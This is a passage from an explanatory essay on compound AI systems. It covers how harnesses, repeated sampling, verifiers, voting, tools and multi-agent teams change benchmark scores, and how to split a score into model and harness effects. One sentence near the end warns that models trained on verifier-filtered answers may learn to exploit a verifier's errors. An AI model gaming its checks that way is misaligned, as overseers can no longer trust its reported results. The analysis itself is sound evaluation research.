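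But if the only correct answer is 100 tokens long and there are 50,000 possible tokens, the expected number of tries is about 10^470, more than any computer could make. A claim about a system's ability therefore needs to specify a budget of time and computation, and this system can't solve the problem within any realistic budget.

Random guessing can work well when there are fewer possibilities. AlphaGeometry used a specially trained language model to propose new points for its diagrams. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) added points at random instead and solved 25 of the 30 olympiad problems, the same score Trinh and colleagues had reported for AlphaGeometry. Simple rules that favour promising points, such as a midpoint that also lies on an existing circle, raised this to 28, also without a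 neural network.

Duan and colleagues replaced AlphaGeometry's engine as well as its language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the language model. Their engine is about 20 times faster and can handle some cases that AlphaGeometry's could not. They also warn that the set has only 30 problems, most of them fairly easy. Still, a system can reach AlphaGeometry's score on this set without any language model.

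#### A strong model with no memory between steps

Suppose a model has to find duplicates among 5,000 invoices but can process only 50 at a time and retains nothing between batches. It may find every duplicate within a batch, but it can't match invoice 12 with invoice 3,400. If the harness keeps a list of the invoices processed so far and lets the model search it, the system can find duplicates across all 5,000.

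Zhang and colleagues describe this as a control problem. Because the model's only memory is what the harness puts in its context, they conclude that adaptation, recovery from errors and coherence over long tasks are properties of the harness, not the model.

That goes too far, because finding the duplicates depends on both the memory and the model. A notebook is only useful if the model writes down the right things and uses them well. Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same ARC-AGI-3 harness, where both could keep notes. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept that a better model makes fewer errors for the harness to handle.

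A defender of the elicitation view could say that a notebook is a normal working condition for an auditor, as good light is for a vase expert. That seems fair, but the notebook is also part of the system, and a company that removes it will miss the duplicates.

#### A weaker model without loss

*Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) tests a program that edits three-dimensional scenes from written requests. The parts of each scene already have names, and the program must work out which part the user means, which operation to apply and what values to use. Gowda tried nine models, from one with half a billion parameters to leading commercial models.

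When the models chose the part and the operation themselves, the smallest model chose the right part 5% of the time and the best model 68%. Gowda then had ordinary software, called the host, make both choices before calling the model, except in ambiguous cases. With this change, eight of the nine models, including the smallest, scored 91% on choosing the part, and all nine scored 86% on choosing the operation.

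Gowda writes the steps that the host fully handles as y = H(x), where x is the request and H is the host. The equation doesn't include the model, so replacing the model can't change y. The smallest model no longer had to choose parts. It didn't get better at choosing them, so this isn't elicitation. On one task still left to the models, naming an unlabelled part, scores ranged from 67% to 100%, and stronger models generally did better.

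The models could be swapped without loss, but the host made two of the commercial ones less accurate. They had chosen the right operation every time when they did the work themselves, but with the host they too scored 86%. The test also had only 88 cases in one program, and it depended on people having named the parts in advance.

### A criterion based on substitution

Checking only whether a system's output responds correctly to the user's question can't show which part computed the answer. Suppose a harness adds a calculator's result to each prompt: "What is 23 + 34? The calculator gives 57." If the user changes 23 to 24, the calculator's result and the model's reply both become 58, and if the user only rewords the question, the reply stays the same. The model seems to pass Harding and Sharadin's test for addition, but it may only be copying. To find out, a tester can change the question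 while keeping the calculator's line at 57, and if the model still answers 57, it is copying.

The same method works for whole systems. An evaluator first fixes the task, the pass mark, the budget and the range of conditions, then replaces only the model and, in a separate test, everything except the model.

| Replace the model | Replace the rest | Where the ability lies |
|---|---|---|
| Success survives | Success is lost | In the rest of the system |
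| Success is lost | Success survives | In the model |
| Success is lost | Success is lost | In the combination |
| Success survives | Success survives | Not settled, because both replacements are good enough |

An ability can belong to the system and not to the model either because another component has it alone (the first row) or because only the combination has it (the third row). Choosing the part in Gowda's editor belongs in the first row. So does the random generator's success, since another random generator would do as well, but removing the verifier would leave only guesses. The word problem and the invoices belong in the third row. Naming a capital city usually belongs in the second row, because a model that knows the answer can give it through almost any interface.

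Most real results are less clear-cut, so it is more useful to ask how much of the score remains when the model changes. Qian and colleagues had the same five builders write harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini and for a stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash. The harnesses narrowed the gap between the two models from 27 percentage points to about 12, so the choice of model still mattered, but less. Because each harness was written for its own model, this result shows the effect of custom harnesses, not the effect of moving one harness between models.

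The answer also depends on the replacements. A new model that can't produce the harness's format will fail for that reason alone. In Gowda's original set-up, more than half of the smallest model's attempts contained no readable operation. A model trained in one harness may also do badly in an unfamiliar one. If a system still works after one calculator is replaced with another, it doesn't need that particular calculator, but it may still need a calculator. Testers should therefore name the replacements along with the result.

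A replacement that works is stronger evidence about whether a system needs a component than a replacement that fails. AlphaGeometry's specially trained language model seemed essential in 2024 because GPT-4 did much worse in its place. That same year, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reported a purely symbolic method that solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry (*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, 2024). By the end of 2025, a better engine with random points had matched AlphaGeometry's original score.

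## How combining components adds ability, and when it does not

Swapping components in and out can show that an ability depends on the combination, but not why the combination works. A short probability calculation often explains why, and also shows when combining components stops helping.

### Trying many times

If one call to a model succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent calls succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that is right 10% of the time therefore has an 88% chance of producing at least one right answer in 20 independent tries.

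In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on maths and programming problems. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same harness solved 26.7% for $51.

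These models are now old, but the way coverage grows is still informative. A benchmark usually mixes problems with very different values of p, the chance that a single try succeeds. If half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.001, ten tries will solve just over 50% of them and a thousand tries about 82%. The first few tries bring large gains, and further gains take many more tries. Brown and colleagues found that coverage c, the share of problems solved at least once in k tries, often fits the curve c ≈ exp(a·kᵇ), where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task.

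Repeated attempts do not help when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is close to zero. The Pythia models, an older and weaker family, solved none of the problems in a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each. On a maths benchmark, though, the same number of attempts raised the share of problems that a tiny Pythia model solved at least once from 0.27% to 57%. Many maths answers are short numbers, so some of those successes may have been lucky guesses.

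### Finding the right answer in the pile

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a right answer appears anywhere among the attempts. A user wants one answer, so the system also has to pick out the right one. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite applies when the system can run the tests that determine the score, but a programmer with a newly reported bug may not have a test for it yet.

Brown and colleagues found that a system can generate right answers without reliably selecting them. On the maths benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was right, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then selected one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. The largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

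A verifier closes this gap only if it rarely accepts wrong answers. Suppose that a model is right 10% of the time and that a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are right and pass, and 45 of the 900 wrong ones also pass. An accepted answer is therefore right 100 times out of 145, or 69% of the time. In general, if f is the share of wrong answers that pass, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

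p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula. More tries make the verifier more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. With 20 tries, this system returns a right answer 66% of the time, a wrong one 30% of the time and nothing 4% of the time. With unlimited tries, it returns a right answer 69% of the time, which is still below the 70% that a stronger model achieves on its first call. To make accepted answers 99% reliable, the verifier would have to accept only about one in 900 wrong answers.

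In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same ceiling in real code. They used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs failed the larger set. In many cases, a weaker model could not have matched a single call to GPT-4o, however many tries it had.

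They also gave each right program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. The best number of tries was then often below ten, even with no penalty for computation, and it could be zero when the penalty for a wrong program was greater than 1. This happens because problems that need many tries tend to be hard, and most programs that pass on hard problems are wrong. For example, suppose that each try has a 50% chance of being right on half the problems and a 1% chance on the other half, that 5% of wrong answers pass, and that the penalty is 1. The average reward per problem is 0.22 with one try, peaks at 0.36 with four, and falls to 0.12 with unlimited tries.

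Proof checkers don't have this problem, because a proof that passes is valid, although someone still has to state the theorem correctly. Rejecting some right answers is also less serious than accepting wrong ones, since the system can try again. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people as verifiers, so their experiments don't show how tests written by a model would compare.

### Voting

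Without a verifier, a system can ask a model the same question several times and return the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and each call is independently right with probability p, a majority vote of three calls is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This raises an accuracy of 0.7 to 0.784 but lowers an accuracy of 0.4 to 0.352. With more votes, accuracy approaches 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, because voting favors whichever answer the model gives more often.

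On a test that mixes easy and hard questions, extra votes can help at first and then do harm. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) analysed this case, and in one of its simulated mixtures a single call has a 0.85 probability of being right on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones. If 60% of the questions are easy, one call scores 67%, a vote of five scores 71%, and a very large vote scores 60%. Five votes bring accuracy on the easy questions close to 100%, so further votes can add little, while accuracy on the hard questions starts at 40% and keeps falling as votes are added.

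For two-answer questions like these, Chen, Davis and colleagues derive the best number of calls:

K* = 2 × log[ (α / (1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

Here α is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a right answer on easy and hard ones. The example gives 5.2, or five votes. The rise and fall occurs when p₁ + p₂ is above 1 and α is large enough, which here means above 35%. (The paper's theorem prints the condition on α the wrong way round, but the formula for K* works.)

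When GPT-3.5 judged 500 factual claims, accuracy again rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, a single call gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so a vote over many calls was almost always right. On another, a single call gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a vote over many calls was almost always wrong. The right verdict could have won with 34% if the other votes had been split more evenly among the three wrong verdicts. The decline still occurred when a language model discarded answers it judged wrong before the vote.

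Votes from different models can do better than repeated votes from one model, but only if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right on 70% of questions and their errors are independent, a majority vote scores 78.4%. The vote scores 70% if they all fail on the same questions, 100% if no two fail on the same question, and 55% if every question one model misses is also missed by exactly one other. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which models to combine. Adding weak models to a strong one can also lower accuracy. If a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two models that are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 79% of the time.

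### Merging answers from copies of one model

A system can also merge several answers into a new one, for example by joining two reading lists or keeping only the items that appear in both. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) ask when merging can produce a result that no single call to the same model would.

The theory describes an output as a list of amounts, such as how much of a reading list covers each topic. It assumes that the model has limits, written as linear inequalities between the amounts. It also assumes that the designer's prompts can only ask for broad features, each of which depends on a weighted sum of the amounts. Given a prompt and a budget, the model returns whichever output within its limits best satisfies the prompt. Merging outputs adds ability if the designer can get each of them with some prompt but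 can't get the merged result with any prompt.

There are three ways for this to happen. In the examples below, [a, b, c] is an output with amounts a, b and c.

In feasibility expansion, merging outputs gives a result that the model can't produce in one call. Suppose an output is written as [a, b, c], where c is wanted and a and b are flaws, and the model can't produce c without at least as much of a and b combined. It can return [1, 0, 1] and [0, 1, 1], which have different flaws. Keeping only what they share gives [0, 0, 1], which has c without either flaw. Similarly, two lists of references might each contain invented papers, but different ones, so that only the real papers appear in both.

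Support expansion helps when a single prompt is too imprecise to get the output a designer wants. Suppose the designer wants a mixture of a and b, and c is a compromise between them. The prompt can ask for the feature a provides and the feature b provides, but c provides some of both. One unit of c scores 0.6 on each feature, while half a unit of a plus half a unit of b scores only 0.5 on each, so the model never returns the mixture. The designer can instead get a and b with separate prompts and combine them.

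In the third mechanism, binding-set contraction, the model could produce pure c, but no prompt leads it to do so. Suppose that each unit of c counts only 0.2 towards each feature and that a and b together can't exceed c. With a budget of two units, pure c scores 0.4 on each feature, while [0.5, 0.5, 1] scores 0.7 on each, so the model always adds some a or b. Asking for one feature at a time gives [1, 0, 1] and [0, 1, 1], and keeping only what the two outputs share leaves pure c.

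Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that merging adds nothing unless at least one of these mechanisms operates. Feasibility expansion alone is always enough, but the other two are enough only in a stronger form, which requires the merged output to differ sufficiently from all the ingredients at once. So if the model has no limits of this kind, keeping only the overlap never helps, however imprecise the prompts are, but joining answers still can. As models improve, filtering out flaws should therefore become less useful, while splitting a request into parts may remain useful as long as people write imprecise prompts.

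They also tried this with GPT-4o-mini, which had to list papers on complexity theory and macroeconomics. The prompts could name only the broader fields of computer science theory and economics. Joining the lists from two prompts gave about 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics, while the closest any single prompt came was 74% and 0%. But when the prompt could name the two narrow topics, one call covered them about equally. The model could already write the list, so merging only made up for the restriction on prompts.

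Filtering had a smaller effect. The aim was a list of blockchain papers with little on distributed systems. Keeping only the papers that appeared in both of two lists reduced the share on distributed systems to 22%, compared with 39% for the closest single prompt, with the same share on blockchain. The prompts could name every topic, so this is better evidence that merging got around a limit of the model. But it is still a toy task, and the theory assumes that the same prompt always gives the same output, so it doesn't cover the gains from repeated sampling. It also doesn't cover whether an answer is correct.

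### Long chains of steps

Agents often need many steps to finish a task, so small error rates compound. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and any error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A harness can raise this probability by checking each step and retrying when the check finds an error. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, the check catches a share d of errors, and the system retries once, the step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p) × d × p.

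| Change to the system | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 95.00% | 36% |
| Catch 80% of errors, retry once | 98.80% | 79% |
| Catch 80% of errors, retry without limit | 98.96% | 81% |
| Catch 95% of errors, retry once | 99.51% | 91% |
| Better model, no checks | 99.00% | 82% |

Adding a fairly good check with one retry helps almost as much here as using a model that makes a fifth as many errors. After the first retry, improving the check helps far more than adding retries, because the damage comes from errors the check misses.

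The system could instead run the whole chain again and check only the final result. With a perfect final check and five full runs, it completes a 20-step task 89% of the time. Checking along the way matters more as tasks get longer. On a 100-step task, checking only the final result of five runs succeeds just 3% of the time, while a system that catches 80% of errors at each step and retries those steps once succeeds 30% of the time.

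The table assumes that retries are independent and that the check never rejects a correct step. A model that receives the same input again may well repeat its mistake, which is why the coding assistant in the empty-basket example added the error message to the prompt. But real agents sometimes correct an error several steps later, so multiplying the step rates can underestimate how often they succeed.

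### Retrieval, tools and context

Gravara and colleagues sort common designs by their purpose, such as saving computation or improving quality. They list two that extend what the system can do: the retriever and the tool executor, which hands a subtask to ordinary software. A developer can update either without retraining the model.

If a retriever finds the right document with probability r, and the model answers correctly with probability a when it has the document and b when it doesn't, the system is right with probability ra + (1 − r)b. With r = 0.8, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, that is 76%, compared with 20% for the model alone. Raising r to 0.95 would bring the system to 87%, while a model that always answered correctly when given the right document would bring it only to 84%, so improving the search first makes more sense for this system. Retrieval can also reduce accuracy by lowering b, because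 irrelevant documents take up space in the prompt and may mislead the model.

Tools help most when they replace one very weak step. Suppose a task has four steps that the model gets right 95% of the time each, and a long multiplication that it gets right 20% of the time. It completes the whole task 16% of the time. A calculator raises that to up to 81%, whereas making the other four steps perfect would raise it only to 20%. The model can still make mistakes in choosing and setting up the calculation.

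Context management matters most on long tasks. If a later step needs ten earlier facts, and each has an independent 95% chance of being kept when the harness shortens the conversation, all ten will be kept only about 60% of the time. The difference between GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in its two harnesses suggests how large the effect can be. Dividing the work among several agents creates a similar risk, since each agent has only the information the others pass on.

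### When several agents beat one

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In decentralised teams, agents debated each other. In centralised teams, an orchestrator divided up the work, checked it and combined the results. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. The experiment covered six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and total computation.

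The team columns give the change relative to a single agent, so +81% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
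| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%. The small differences on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified mean little, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks there.

The two extremes are easier to explain. In Finance-Agent, one agent could research regulation and news, another read company filings, and a third assess operations, without waiting for each other. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the item. In a team of three, only one agent did necessary work. The other two were assigned to research the recipe, which took only an instant lookup, and to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

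Coordination also left fewer tokens for each turn. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a hybrid team took 44, but Kim and colleagues gave both about 4,800 tokens on average. That left roughly 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 110 for the team. The experiment therefore shows whether coordination is worth the tokens it uses when the budget is small and fixed. A team given ten times as many tokens might do better.

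Kim and colleagues' headline finding is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. But these figures are estimates, derived from token use, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller, with independent teams failing 63% of the time and single agents 53%.

The other finding, that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, is best treated as a rough guide. It is plausible, since a good single agent leaves less to gain, and it matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two coding benchmarks. But the interaction between single-agent success and team size, the statistical term that represents the effect, did not hold up when Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six benchmarks. The effect of single-agent success on its own did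 hold up, but it mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easier for a team. On WorkBench, debating teams did slightly better than single agents, which already succeeded 63% of the time.

Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations, but it was much worse at predicting scores on a benchmark it had not been fitted to. A developer with a new kind of task should probably test both a single agent and a team on a sample of it.

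Larger teams bring diminishing returns. Performance peaked at seven agents with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and at fewer with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in debating teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in app development, where token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose, while total token use kept growing. Token counts don't show whether the larger teams built better apps.

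Mixing models rarely helped either. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams of mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model. Mixed debating teams scored 2 points higher, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of that to the stronger member. With Anthropic's models, however, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% when every member was strong. For all three companies, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator.

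### Which tasks gain most

The value of repeated attempts depends heavily on what it costs to check them. Suppose a model fixes a certain kind of bug 10% of the time and each attempt costs 5 cents. A correct fix takes ten attempts on average, so it costs 60 cents if an accurate test costs 1 cent to run. If an engineer instead has to spend $25 worth of time reviewing each attempt, the fix costs about $250, even though the model is equally capable. An engineer who could fix the bug for $100 would then be better off not using the system.

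A cheap, imperfect check can make a system worthwhile if a more reliable check follows it. If the test accepts every correct fix and 5% of the wrong ones, the engineer can review only the attempts that pass. That reduces the average number of reviews per correct fix from 10 to 1.45, and the total cost to about $37.

Formal mathematics and programming with good tests therefore have the most to gain from repeated attempts. Research tasks can gain from several agents when their parts are separate, as in Finance-Agent. Questions that depend on recent facts or exact calculation gain from search and tools. The prospects are worst for long tasks in which every step depends on the one before and nobody can tell until the end whether something has gone wrong. Business strategy is an example, because the result may take years to appear and the company can't go back and try a different plan.

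When answers are easy to check, developers can also improve the model itself. Stroebl and colleagues note that developers of reasoning models generate many answers, keep those that pass a verifier, and train on them. A verifier therefore often helps a compound system most on the tasks where the next model will need it least. But if the verifier accepts some wrong answers, the next model may also learn to exploit those errors.

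## Measuring the system separately from the model

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, so a single score can't show how much each contributed. Zhang and colleagues write the score of model M in harness H as B(M, H). To separate the two contributions, a tester can use the substitution method, replacing either the model or the harness while keeping the other fixed.

Even then, there may be no single answer. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested several models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. These are the average scores of two of the models over ten runs:

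| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% | 49.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% | 32.9% |
| Average | 47.45% | 34.65% | 41.05% |

On average, Devstral-2 leads by 16.3 percentage points. But it leads by 32.1 points in nano-agent and by only 0.5 in R2E-Gym, so the average describes neither harness. The part of a score that depends on the particular pairing is called the interaction:

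B(M, H) = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

Devstral-2 in nano-agent scores 63.50, compared with an overall average of 41.05. Devstral-2 is 8.15 points better than the average model here, and nano-agent is 6.40 points better than the average harness. Adding those two differences to the overall average gives 55.60, so the combination scores 7.90 points more than expected from the model and harness separately.

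The same split works for a whole grid of scores. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so its unit is the squared percentage point. If every model runs in every harness, then

total variance = model variance + harness variance + interaction variance

which for this grid is 66.4 + 41.0 + 62.4 = 169.8. Random differences between runs also end up in these three terms, and only reruns can show how large they are.

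### Locked-harness and factorial comparisons

A locked-harness comparison runs every model in the same harness. It takes few resources, and no developer can win by writing better software around its model. It shows which model does better in that harness, but not whether the order would hold in another. Devstral-2 would score twice as high as DeepSWE-preview in a test locked to nano-agent, but the two would tie in one locked to R2E-Gym. The choice of harness isn't neutral either, because DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it in R2E-Gym.

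A factorial comparison runs several models in each of several harnesses, so it can separate the effects of the model, the harness and their interaction. Zhang and colleagues consider two models in two harnesses the smallest valid design, with the same tasks, limits and scoring throughout. The number of benchmark runs grows quickly, since testing five models in five harnesses three times per combination takes 75 runs.

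Testers can also give each model the best harness available. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from December 2025, recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best AI can do. Tests of leading products compare whole systems, so they can't show which company has the better model.

### Three models in three harnesses

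Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model twice in each of three harnesses, with a limit of 50 steps per task:

- **Minimal:** keeps the whole history in order, gives long tool descriptions, and doesn't retry failed tools or check the model's work.
- **Improved:** summarises old steps and retrieves relevant ones, offers fewer tools with shorter descriptions, explains errors clearly and retries failed tools.
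- **Full:** adds a self-check at every step, detects repeated actions and contradictions, and can return to an earlier checkpoint.

The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average | Variance across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 | 29.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 12.17 |
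| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 | 13.72 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 | 18.48 |
| Variance across models | 1.72 | 1.17 | 4.22 | | |

GLM-5.1's scores, for example, are 5.67 points below, 1.67 below and 7.33 above its average, so their variance, the mean of the squared distances, is 29.56. The average variance is 18.48 across harnesses and 2.37 across models. Dividing the first by the second gives Zhang and colleagues' headline ratio of 7.8.

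That 7.8 ratio counts the interaction between model and harness in both its numerator and its denominator. The full split is about 0.6 squared points for the model, 16.7 for the harness and 1.8 for the interaction. Adding the interaction gives 18.5 for the harness and 2.4 for the model, the two numbers in the ratio. Without the interaction, the ratio would be about 30. The harness mattered more in this grid either way, but 7.8 does not measure how many times more.

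The top model also changes with the harness, from GPT-5.4 in the minimal one to Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. There are nine ways to compare two of the three models across two of the three harnesses, and the models swap places in six of them.

The logs may explain why the harnesses' results differed. In the minimal harness, models often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of information in the long history, or broke something else. The full harness caught many failed edits and useless test commands before the model submitted its answer.

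### How much is noise?

Three of the six reversals depend on gaps of half a point, a difference of one task in one of the two runs. GLM-5.1 beat Kimi K2.6 by half a point in the minimal harness, and Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by the same margin in the improved one. Both pairs tied in the first run, which had only three reversals.

The other three reversals depend on gaps of 2 to 5 points. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated an identical test ten times, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was mostly between 1 and 1.8 points on 500 tasks, which implies about 2.2 to 4 points on 100 tasks. Even with two runs per cell, noise of that size alone would produce an interaction of about 1.1 to 3.6 squared points and a model effect of 0.6 to 1.8. Zhang and colleagues found an interaction of 1.8 and a model effect of 0.6. By this estimate, their experiment gives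 no good evidence that the three models differed at all, and the 7.8 is the harness effect divided by a number that is mostly noise, although the harness effect itself is far too large to be noise.

Zhang and colleagues' own reruns suggest much less noise, because the two runs never differed by more than one point in any cell. If that is typical, the remaining three reversals are probably real, at least on these 100 tasks. But such close agreement is surprising. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that 6 to 8% of outcomes changed when they repeated a test with one model on 445 tasks from the same benchmark. If 7% of outcomes changed here, the chance of all nine pairs of runs agreeing this closely would be less than one in a thousand. More runs would resolve this, but *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites calculations by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting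 a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

### The choice of models and harnesses

Zhang and colleagues chose models that were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, and designed harnesses that differed widely. Both choices tend to raise the ratio. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the model variance would have been about 102 squared points, and the ratio would have fallen from 7.8 to about 0.2 with no change in the harnesses' effects. Leaving out the minimal harness would have reduced the ratio from 7.8 to 3.3. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that 7.8 is universal, and they limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability.

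Liu and Han made nearly the opposite choices. They tested seven models of very different strength in three finished products: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a small harness with a single tool. Applying the same split to their results on the 45 hardest tasks, with reruns averaged, gives a very different picture:

| Source of variance (squared points) | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and Han |
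|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.6 | 257 |
| Harness | 16.7 | 0.5 |
| Interaction, including noise | 1.8 | 12 |

Each split is correct for its own grid, but neither shows whether models or harnesses matter more in general, because the result depends on which models and harnesses the tester includes.

Liu and Han also compared each change with a rerun. On the hard tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. On the larger set of 445 tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

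Oddly, a minimal harness lowered scores by 10 points in Zhang and colleagues' tests but hardly at all in Liu and Han's. The 50-step limit may be part of the reason, since a harness that wastes steps does more harm when fewer are available. On the hard tasks, one of Liu and Han's models took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, so a limit of 50 would have interrupted much of its work in both.

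Particular pairings of model and harness can show large effects even when the average is near zero. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit, and 34 attempts ended that way. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though the increase could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

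Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, also found small differences in pass rates. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each:

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% |

The largest gap between harnesses is 8 points, which is only four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from zero to 18 points. The study's breakdown of failures also lists up to two fewer solved tasks per cell than these percentages imply. The study is therefore weak evidence of a difference between harnesses, but it can't rule out a fairly large one.

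The systems differed more clearly in how they failed. OpenHands-SDK submitted plausible but wrong solutions in 14 of 100 attempts, while Vats and Golev recorded none for the other two. A user would have to check OpenHands-SDK's work more carefully, even though its pass rate was as high as any.

### Where large gaps come from

Other tests have found much larger gaps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. For some benchmarks, it compares a harness designed for the task with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers. Zhang and colleagues cite gaps of 34 points for GPT-5 and nearly 48 for o4-mini from the same leaderboard.

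*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collects 64 cases, mostly from this leaderboard, of one model with scores in two harnesses. The median gap between the two scores was about 16 points. That probably overstates the usual effect, since each score is a single snapshot, and for some benchmarks Donahue compared each model's highest-scoring system with its lowest.

Epoch AI reports that changing the harness shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and calls the harness the biggest influence on the score. The same post describes technical faults that can look like differences in ability. Some companies that host models cut off replies early, and one ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so all three effort levels gave the same result. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a basic connection to the benchmark and 73.4%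 with a complete one, a gap that is weak evidence about the harness's design.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) provides a more controlled test, keeping the model, tasks and tools the same and changing one package of settings within a single harness. The original version keeps the full conversation in the prompt and stops when the context window is full. The revised version shortens old tool results once the prompt fills half the window, but always keeps the four newest in full. It also prevents a few common command errors and tells the model to try something else when the model keeps repeating a failed command.

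Lewis tested both versions with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Context window, in tokens | Solved, original | Solved, revised |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
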